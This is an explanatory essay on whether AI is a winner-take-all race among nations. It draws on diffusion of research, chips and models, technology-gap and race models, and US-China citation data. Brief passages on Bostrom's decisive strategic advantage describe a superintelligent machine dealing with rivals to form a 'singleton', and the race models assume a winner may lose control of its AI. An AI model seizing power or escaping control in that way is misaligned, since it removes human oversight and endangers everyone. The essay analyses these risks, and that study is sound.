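# Is AI a winner-take-all contest among nations? The evidence on how research, researchers and computing power spread

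## What it would mean for one country to win

Many politicians and company heads describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race between countries, above all the United States and China. Some add that the leading country will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. By AI they mostly mean large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The most capable models at a given time make up the *frontier*. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built most of these models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are behind, though people disagree about how far.

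How much a country gains by leading depends largely on *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge, people, models and machines from the country where they originate to others. If diffusion is slow, the leader has something other countries lack, but if it is fast, they can soon use the research the leader paid for.

### The claim and the denial

The best-known version of the claim is Vladimir Putin's. On 1 September 2017 he told students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world", according to the Associated Press report *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017). But in the same talk he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a *monopoly*, a period in which only one country has a given capability. He also promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its technology, as it was already doing with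 nuclear technology, according to GantNews.

The US government made the claim official in July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has the heading "Winning the Race". In it, three senior officials wrote that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance". They expected that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" (roughly, the chips, models and applications) would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026).

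Unlike Putin and Trump, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a reason why a lead might last. He wrote in a January 2025 essay that because AI systems can eventually help to build better AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted by 404 Media in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). In this process, usually called *recursive self-improvement*, each better AI system helps to produce the next. Amodei said it was unclear whether such a lead would last.

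Others reject the idea of a race that one country can win. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that "there's no such thing as winning the race", because he sees no finish line and expects the United States and China to go on copying from each other. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who follows Chinese AI, criticizes the reasoning behind the idea. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares Anthropic's writing on China to religious dogma, whose holders do not question their beliefs and will not consider contrary evidence.

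### Three premises

The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is too vague to test. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) asks what one would first need to know, including which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a small advantage on a frontier model would become military domination. The claim depends on three premises, all of which must be true.

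1. The leader's advantage does not close.
2. Rivals cannot obtain the same capability by other means, such as copying, buying, renting, hiring or stealing.
3. The advantage turns into power or wealth that others cannot match.

Evidence on whether the advantage closes comes from formal models, which work out the conditions under which a lead grows or shrinks, and from tests of AI models from different countries, which measure what has happened so far. Informal estimates of the American lead have shrunk a lot. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022, that people spoke of months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and that they first spoke of weeks in July 2026. Those are impressions, and the last was only days old. The article also discloses that Chow's newspaper belongs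 to Alibaba, which made one of the models in question. Even solid evidence of narrowing would not refute Amodei, because his argument concerns a period when AI does most of the research, and there has been little of that so far.

A country's lead in AI can be measured in time or in capability. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between them on a given date. Suppose the leader's best model gains ten points a year on some test and the follower reaches every score six months later. The gap is then five points. If both double their pace and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to ten points. Reports of a steady lag and a widening gap between the same two countries can therefore both be right.

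Measuring the gap on a single date can also mislead, because companies release models in bursts. ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The July ranking alone would have suggested that China was almost level with the United States, but American companies released newer models between the two dates.

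There is more varied evidence on the premise that rivals cannot get the capability some other way. It includes scientific papers and who cites them, researchers' careers, records of copying, counts of chips, and cases in which governments cut off scientific exchange. The premise can be false even if the leader remains the better inventor, because a follower that can copy will catch up to where the leader was some months ago without discovering anything itself.

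How a lead would turn into power or wealth gets the least attention in the speeches. One close historical comparison is the four years after 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. For AI, Furman thinks the value of a lead depends on the use. In cybersecurity and military espionage, he told Sweet, the second-best model "just may not work". For most other purposes, he compares frontier models to cars that go from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to a few racing drivers while everybody else does fine with far less. The White House's own plan partly supports this view. It attributes the present bottleneck more to slow adoption, especially by large, established organisations, than to any shortage of models. If that is right, a country whose hospitals and factories use the second-best model well could gain more than the leader does. Bauschard adds that a better model would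 also have to outweigh any advantage a rival had in manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

The premises also interact, because how long a lead must last depends on how quickly its holder can use it. A lead that closes after a year may still decide the contest if its holder can do something irreversible within that year. Six months is more than enough for a country that can disable its rival's defences in a week, but it is a short time if the gains depend on rebuilding an economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*.

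### Races, arms races and winner-take-all contests

In a *race*, rivals hurry because each wants to be ahead. An *arms race* is a race for military reasons. In a *winner-take-all contest*, the first to succeed gets nearly all the gains and the rest cannot catch up. People switch between these terms within a sentence, and then treat evidence of a race as evidence of a winner-take-all contest.

The White House's favourite comparison, the space race, shows that a race need not be winner-take-all. "Just like we won the space race", officials wrote, America must win the AI race. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first human being in 1961, but the Americans still reached orbit, and they landed on the Moon in 1969. Both countries ended up with rockets, satellites and crewed flights, even though the race had a strong military motive. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in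 January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer repeated a description of it as AI's "Sputnik moment", as *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts. He meant it as a wake-up call, but Sputnik is also an example of an early lead that did not last.

A contest can be winner-take-all without military force. Furman's examples are Google in search and Meta in social networking, and he explains their dominance by network effects: "If you were on Facebook, I needed to be on Facebook." Each new user made the service more valuable to others, so the largest network kept growing while smaller ones lost users. He sees nothing comparable in chat assistants so far, because one person can use ChatGPT while a friend uses Claude, and switching is easy. Investors have nevertheless valued the AI companies as if one of them would take most of the market, which Furman regards as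 an open question. His argument is about companies competing for customers and does not address recursive self-improvement, where the advantage would come from the research itself rather than from a network of users.

An arms race can do harm even if nobody can win it. Three days after Putin's talk, Elon Musk wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war (The Moscow Times, *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III*, 2017). That danger can arise merely because governments believe the first country to succeed will take all. The belief makes them hurry whether or not it is true, so their hurry is not evidence that it is true.

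There may also be more than one race. Heather West, who leads the technology practice at the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told Kliment in *What is the “AI race” anyway?* that the United States is winning the race for the most capable model, China the race to get people around the world to use its models, and Europe the race to regulate. Her scoring is debatable, but three simultaneous winners are hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all contest.

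### One winner, or two countries far ahead

Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* distinguishes a "unipolar" world, in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI, from a "bipolar" world, in which China has it too. Amodei argues for stricter export controls to bring about the unipolar world.

Much of the evidence cited for a single winner supports only the view that two countries lead. Furman counts two major players, and says Europe has an acceptable frontier model but is not in the running. If the United States and China together hold most of the world's AI chips and employ most of its leading researchers, that would show how far other countries trail them, but not whether either can leave the other behind. A government in Brasília or Nairobi may care more about how far it trails the leaders, since it will depend on foreign models whether one country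 leads or two, though having two suppliers would at least give it some bargaining power. West thinks coalitions of middle powers could compete for parts of the industry. She mentions Canada, which has land, electric power and a skilled workforce, and the Gulf states, which have capital and, for now, access to chips.

### How companies make a frontier model, and what can cross a border

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, together with a fairly short program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training finds good values for these numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the program guess the next word in a passage (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of these guesses, the model can write fluent prose and working code. The developer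 then trains it further on worked examples and on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

Developing an AI model takes five ingredients. *Ideas* include the basic design, which for nearly all of today's language models is the Transformer, and constant improvements that make training more efficient. Willison's note on *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes Amodei's description of how such improvements "shift the curve", meaning that the same money buys a better model. *Researchers* know which ideas work at full scale, much of which companies don't publish. West lists the decades-long movement of talent to Silicon Valley first among her reasons for the American lead, ahead of investment. *Data* comes from the public web, books, code, examples that developers commission, and increasingly other models.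 *Chips* do the arithmetic. A developer links many thousands of specialised processors, most of them Nvidia's, for weeks or months. *Compute* is the common word for the processing power, chiefly from these chips, that developers use to train and run models. The buildings that house the chips need enough *electricity* to strain a national grid.

These things travel very differently.

| Ingredient | How it reaches another country | What holds it back |
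|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Papers, published code, conversation | Company secrecy |
| Researchers | They emigrate, or return home after training abroad | Visas, pay, security rules |
| Data | Anyone can copy the public web | Private archives, licences |
| Chips | Sale, smuggling, or rental over the internet | Export controls; very few manufacturers |
| Electricity | Hardly at all, except inside rented compute | Power stations and grids take years to build |
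| The finished model | Download, theft, or paid access | The developer keeps the weights secret or turns customers away |

Chips dominate the policy debate because they are physical goods made in a handful of factories, so governments can in principle stop them at the border. Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the same company, was more careful, calling chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable" factor that could let China close the gap. That wording covers only what a government can withhold and leaves open how much other factors matter. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that chip controls would hinder. Electricity favours China. According to the official summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, American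 energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

A trained AI model is a file. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes that file for anyone in the world to download, run and modify, and cannot take it back. The White House encourages American companies to do this, arguing that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". It also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. It is hard to see how it can fully achieve both aims, since an adversary can download an open model as easily as an ally can.

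Most of the leading American developers keep their best weights secret and sell access over the internet. Rivals abroad can still copy part of a model's ability through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. They send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to respond in the same way, so they need only the text of its answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", and China's government calls the accusations unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

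A country that obtains a model by download or distillation still needs enough chips to run it for millions of users or as thousands of automated researchers. Export controls could therefore limit what a follower does with a capability even if they fail to stop the follower from acquiring it.

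## Models of a race and of a growing lead

A lead lasts if the leader finds new things faster than its followers can copy them. Nelson and Phelps gave economists a simple model of this in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), which tried to explain how education makes economies grow. They noted that better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner than other farmers, and proposed that schooling speeds up copying. In their model, the best available technology improves at a constant rate, and the technology people actually use improves at a rate proportional to the gap between the two.

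A follower far behind therefore grows quickly, because it has a lot to copy. It slows down as it gets closer, until it is growing as fast as the frontier but is still some way behind. The distance disappears only if the frontier stops moving. It is larger when the frontier moves faster and smaller when there is more education.

### A lag that settles

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied the idea to whole countries and let the follower make discoveries of its own. The same reasoning works for two countries competing in AI. Put each country's capability on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications. The leader's log capability grows at a rate g per year. The follower's grows at a rate f, from its own research, plus k times the gap, from what it learns from the leader. The number k sums up diffusion in all its forms, from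 published papers to hiring, distillation and theft. Then:

change in the gap per year = g − f − k × gap

The gap stops changing when it reaches (g − f)/k. Dividing that gap by the leader's speed, g, gives the lag, (1 − f/g)/k.

Suppose that g = 2, f = 1 and k = 2 per year, values chosen only for illustration. With g = 2, the leader's capability doubles about every four months. The gap settles at 0.5, so the leader is about 1.6 times as capable, and the lag settles at 3 months. If the leader's government halves k, the gap doubles to 1 (a factor of 2.7) and the lag to 6 months. The size of the initial lead makes no difference in the long run. With k = 2, half of any gap above 0.5 disappears about every four months.

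If the leader speeds up to g = 10 while f stays at 1 and k at 2, the lag is 5.4 months and the leader is 90 times as capable. At g = 20, the lag is 5.7 months and the leader is about 13,000 times as capable. The capability gap grows without bound as g increases, but the lag never exceeds 1/k, which is six months here.

That ceiling on the lag depends on how one assumes copying works. Nelson and Phelps assumed that copying strengthens with the ratio between leader and follower, so a follower far behind catches up very fast. Benhabib and Spiegel compared this with a "logistic" version, in which copying never adds more than a fixed amount to the follower's growth, perhaps because a country finds very advanced technology hard to use. The table gives results for all three versions with f = 1 and a copying rate of 2.

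| How copying responds to the gap | Leader grows at 2 | Leader grows at 4 | Leader grows at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the ratio (Nelson and Phelps) | 2.4 months; 1.5 times as capable | 2.7 months; 2.5 times | 2.0 months; 5.5 times |
| With the logarithm of the ratio | 3.0 months; 1.6 times | 4.5 months; 4.5 times | 5.4 months; 90 times |
| Up to a fixed maximum (logistic) | 4.2 months; 2 times | Lag grows for ever | Lag grows for ever |

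In the logistic version, a follower falls behind permanently once the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's own rate plus the most it can gain by copying, a total of 3 here. The same acceleration can therefore shorten the lag, lengthen it up to a limit, or make it permanent, and only evidence can show which of these happens.

Benhabib and Spiegel looked for such evidence in the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and their results favoured the logistic version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. These results come from a preliminary draft and concern whole economies, so they are weak evidence about AI laboratories. China is surely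 above any comparable threshold for AI, but a country with few chips and few researchers might not be.

Lately, poorer countries have more often been catching up than falling further behind. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the last 25 years a "great convergence", in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones, and contrasts that period with what generative AI will bring.

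### When a short lag is a large gap

Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 3.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same seven-month lag makes the leader 128 times as capable.

This is the best argument that a short lag could become decisive. Recursive self-improvement would raise g, perhaps a lot, and a few months would then bring as much progress as several years do now. For the lag to be decisive, it must also be true that copying does not speed up along with research. The measure of capability must also correspond to something that matters in a conflict or an economy, and a model that can complete tasks 128 times as long does not make its owner 128 times as powerful.

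Nick Bostrom made the argument famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Whether a project gains such a lead depends on how the lag between projects compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Several projects will probably go through that transition together if it takes years, but the leader may finish before anyone else begins if it takes weeks. According to a blog summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought that a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other might have enough time to deal with its potential rivals and establish a "singleton", a single power with no equal or superior.

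Others state the conclusion without the conditions. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the case for racing, treats this claim as one that needs its own defence, and first considers whether it is possible at all to build an AI that would give one of today's superpowers such an advantage.

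Bostrom's critics usually object that technology rarely advances in sudden leaps. They expect many projects to improve together, trading with and stealing from each other, and think no single project is likely to produce more innovations than all the others combined. If one did pull ahead, the others could form a coalition against it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted most of that picture but argued that one project could still get far enough ahead. He supposed that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, he reasoned, a lead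 of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the faster pace. A project wouldn't need to out-invent the rest of the world to get such a lead, because it could use everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in this way at 30% or more.

His example contains an arithmetic mistake. He equated a six-month lead in this future with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times six months is 5 to 50 years, and the low end of that range is well short of the thirty years he needed.

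Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two otherwise identical projects start three years apart and each relies on its own secret discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows as progress accelerates, but its lead in time stays at three years. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which both projects can use, its lead in time shrinks dramatically even as its lead in ideas grows slightly. Keeping a three-year lead while everything accelerates would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

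A commenter then asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". Much of the disagreement about short leads is over this question. Faster progress helps the leader if the advantage depends on how much better its weapons and software are. But if the leader needs calendar time to build factories or persuade allies, faster progress doesn't lengthen a lead of a few months.

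The other open question is what happens to k. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because humans would still do them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, went further, arguing that once AIs do all the research, no human employee knows the secrets, so there is nobody to bribe or hire away. The commenter also expected the leader's AIs to be good at keeping out hackers. But AI could speed up copying too. A follower's own systems can read every paper, test every rumour about a rival's methods and query a rival's model millions of times.

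### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The leading AI country might dominate the others by outgrowing them, without fighting anyone. Forethought, a research organisation, examined this possibility in an essay it describes as speculative and tentative.

Countries have lately doubled their output about every thirty years. If the American and British economies grow at the same rate, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large. Forethought argues that larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones after AGI, meaning here AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend in turn. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

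To illustrate the argument, Forethought uses the formula Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and a is a constant. The larger country's output goes to infinity at a certain date, which is impossible, so the formula can hold only for a while. If one country starts twice as large as another, it is six times as large four fifths of the way to that date and 51 times as large 98% of the way there. Yet both countries move along the same curve, and the smaller one reaches every level of output a fixed time after the larger, as with Kokotajlo's two cars.

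Trade is a problem for this argument. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other three quarters trade with one another, they form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could pass that threshold, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure makes sense if one multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3 (73%), rather than the share, which would give 200%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

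Forethought considers the need for self-sufficiency less of an obstacle. No country can make advanced chips alone, and without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print them. But if cutting off trade temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, the larger economy would still be larger. Its government could also use the threat to negotiate better terms, or separate from its trading partners gradually.

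Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that the model did better when it ran for longer before answering, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Foreigners can distil any model they can pay to use and take apart any robot they can buy. To stop this, a government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

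Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. If American AI systems told German workers how to build better robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. It considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend today's export controls against authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc would then have to worry about being left behind themselves. If 51 equal partners outgrew 49 others, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent that.

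Even then, growth alone would not make the lead permanent. Once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, it would stop growing and the others would catch up. To stay ahead, it would have to use its lead to take something the others could not take back. Forethought's example is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% could claim nearly everything.

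The essay also calculates how fast a single company's physical capital would have to grow during a temporary lead to exceed the rest of the world's. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world (nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion). Forethought originally estimated that after AGI each doubling would take about a year, though it later added that it had come to see faster doubling as more plausible.

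### Races in which rivals cut corners

Game theorists have studied how competitors behave if they believe that being first matters a great deal. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

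If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. Close races are therefore dangerous. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the winner's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Surprisingly, giving teams more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give zero risk if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. But a team that knows a rival is close will take risks even when both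 are strong. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk when nobody knows anything rises from zero to 60%.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) objected to the assumption that the highest score always wins, because research involves luck. Their two-country version of the game has a parameter for decisiveness, m, which Armstrong and his co-authors had in effect made infinite. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than the other's wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 65% when m = 6, and 99% when m = 50.

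When decisiveness is low, a country gains little by cutting corners, so it cuts few. Knowing a rival's capability then reduces the risk overall, because countries often discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge became the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness, m, was above about 6. The warning about too much information therefore applies to fairly decisive races between hostile countries, including races in which a small lead falls well short of guaranteeing victory. The researchers also found that the danger increases if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each country then benefits less from its own caution.

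Their historical examples fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen as illustrations. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force wrongly believed that it was far behind, and this led to an arms race in which the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

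### How the size of the prize changes the result

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) say that no country would stop while its rival continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines when stopping would be in a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the winner takes all when W = 1. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of C, which can be greater than the value of winning.

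Roussel and colleagues give formulas for how large C must be before a country prefers to pause. For equally capable countries that are fairly certain superintelligence is possible (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model), these give:

| Winner's advantage W | A country pauses if its rival pauses | A country pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | If C is above 1.6 | If C is above 8.9 |
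| 0.7 | If C is above 0.8 | If C is above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Always | If C is above 2.0 |

When W = 1, both countries race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each country does whatever it expects the other to do, so a pause depends on trust. With a smaller prize, less fear of disaster is enough to make a pause worthwhile. But even at W = 0.3, two countries that distrust each other can keep racing if C is below 2.0.

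Unequal countries behave differently. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, and the leader's probability of winning drops to 62%.

The exact thresholds deserve little confidence. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the thresholds for W = 1 change from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.9 and 5.2. The model also treats the choice as a single decision by two governments that agree on C, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues rely mostly on events of 2023 and 2024, such as the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, to show that governments increasingly fear losing control. In September 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that his estimate of W is high.

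None of these games can show that AI is a winner-take-all contest, because the value of winning is an assumption in each. In the two-team example from *Racing to the Precipice*, halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%, and with no enmity the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. The technology-gap model assumes no prize, but the values of g, f and k still have to come from evidence.

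Diffusion can both reduce and increase the danger in these races. If the loser will soon have most of what the winner has, W and e are smaller and both sides have less reason to take risks. But diffusion also keeps rivals close together, and close rivals who still care a lot about winning are the most tempted to cut corners. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so help from the leader could increase the risk.

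A leader can also offer its knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact doesn't need an outside power to enforce it. When being first is very valuable, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is within a certain range.

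## Evidence from papers, citations and co-authorship

Researchers abroad can read a paper as soon as its authors post it. Databases list each paper's authors, their workplaces and the papers they cite, so researchers can count each country's papers and measure how closely countries are connected through citations and co-authorship. In the technology-gap model, learning from published research is one part of k, the rate at which a follower learns from the leader. These measures do not give a value for k, but they show whether this kind of learning is growing or shrinking.

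A country's share of papers shows where research takes place. A citation shows that researchers knew of someone else's work, or at least listed it. A joint paper shows that people in two countries worked together, so they could also share what rarely gets published, such as which methods failed. Publication databases assign papers to countries by the researchers' workplace, not their nationality, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American, and one from an American company's Beijing laboratory counts as Chinese.

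### Who publishes the most

China now publishes more AI research than the United States, and its papers receive more citations in total. Chinese papers made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a newsletter article based on the Index, gives China 17.8% of all AI papers in 2024 and 20.6% of citations, compared with 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States. If the paper and citation shares cover the same papers, the average American paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

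By contrast, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that China's share of high-impact papers in 2025 is well above its share of all papers, while the United States and the European Union each have a slightly smaller share of high-impact papers than of all papers. It also warns that citations are not a measure of quality, since they depend partly on the size and habits of a country's research community. In a country with many AI researchers, there are more people who may cite their compatriots.

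The shift towards China is recent. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 and assigned each to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory. The United States had 25% of the papers and 44% of the most-cited 1%, against 18% and 11% for China. The database lacks papers in Chinese, so it understates Chinese output. The figures are not directly comparable with the AI Index, but both show China's share of the most-cited papers rising.

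Patents are more unevenly distributed. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, but American patents receive more than half of later patents' citations to AI patents, according to CIW. China leads in papers but not in models. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones.

### More joint papers, but fewer than chance would give

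Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other two countries, according to *Chart of the week* (Jassem, 2025). Raymond Perrault, co-chair of the AI Index steering committee, told Stanford HAI that collaboration between the two countries had also grown much more than between any other pair.

But countries that do a lot of international research will write many papers together even if they choose their partners at random. In 2021, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, yet papers with France made up 15% of Tunisia's international papers and 5% of Italy's. The American statistical agency NCSES therefore maps collaboration twice in *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration*, once by the number of joint papers and once after adjusting for how much each country publishes.

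Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, from which the French example comes, made a more elaborate correction. They collected nearly 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, and another 1.2 million papers on other subjects, up to 2023, that cite them. For each year they built a network of co-authorship and a network of citations between countries. They then generated 500 random versions of each network. In these, every country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of cross-border papers or citations, but chance decided how much it had with each partner. Statisticians call such a random version a *null model*. It gives an expected number of links for every pair of countries, and a score:

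z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation of the random links

A positive z means that two countries are more closely connected than expected by chance. The baseline includes only a country's international work, so the score shows how a country divides its foreign collaboration, but not how open it is to collaborating with foreigners.

Gallo and colleagues called a tie significant if its z averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had significant co-authorship ties with 46 countries, spread over South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had a similar total number of international papers but significant ties with only 17 countries and territories, mostly neighbours or places with old connections, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong. The tie between the United States and China was not significant, and from 2000 to 2021 it fell further and further below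 expectation in both co-authorship and citations.

Yet the two countries have been the world's busiest pair since 2008 on both measures, and the raw numbers have kept rising. An invented example shows how collaboration can grow and still fall short of what chance would predict. Suppose every international paper has two places, one for each country, and American researchers fill 200 of the world's 1,000 places while Chinese researchers fill 50. Random pairing would give about 200 × 50 / 1,000 = 10 American-Chinese papers. Some years later the Americans fill 400 places out of 2,000 and the Chinese 300, so random pairing would give 60. If the actual number has gone from 10 to 40, collaboration has quadrupled but is a third below expectation. Similarly, as China's research output grew, random pairing would have produced far more American-Chinese collaboration than actually occurred.

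Joint papers became a larger share of both American and Chinese AI research between 2005 and 2018. Tables in an early version of AlShebli and colleagues' study imply that under 1% of AI papers led from the United States had a Chinese co-author in 2005, and about 6% in 2018. The share of Chinese-led papers with an American co-author rose by a similar amount. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found that the share of American papers with Chinese co-authors kept rising, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors has slipped slightly since 2017. Both shares are based on the same joint papers, but China's total output grew faster.

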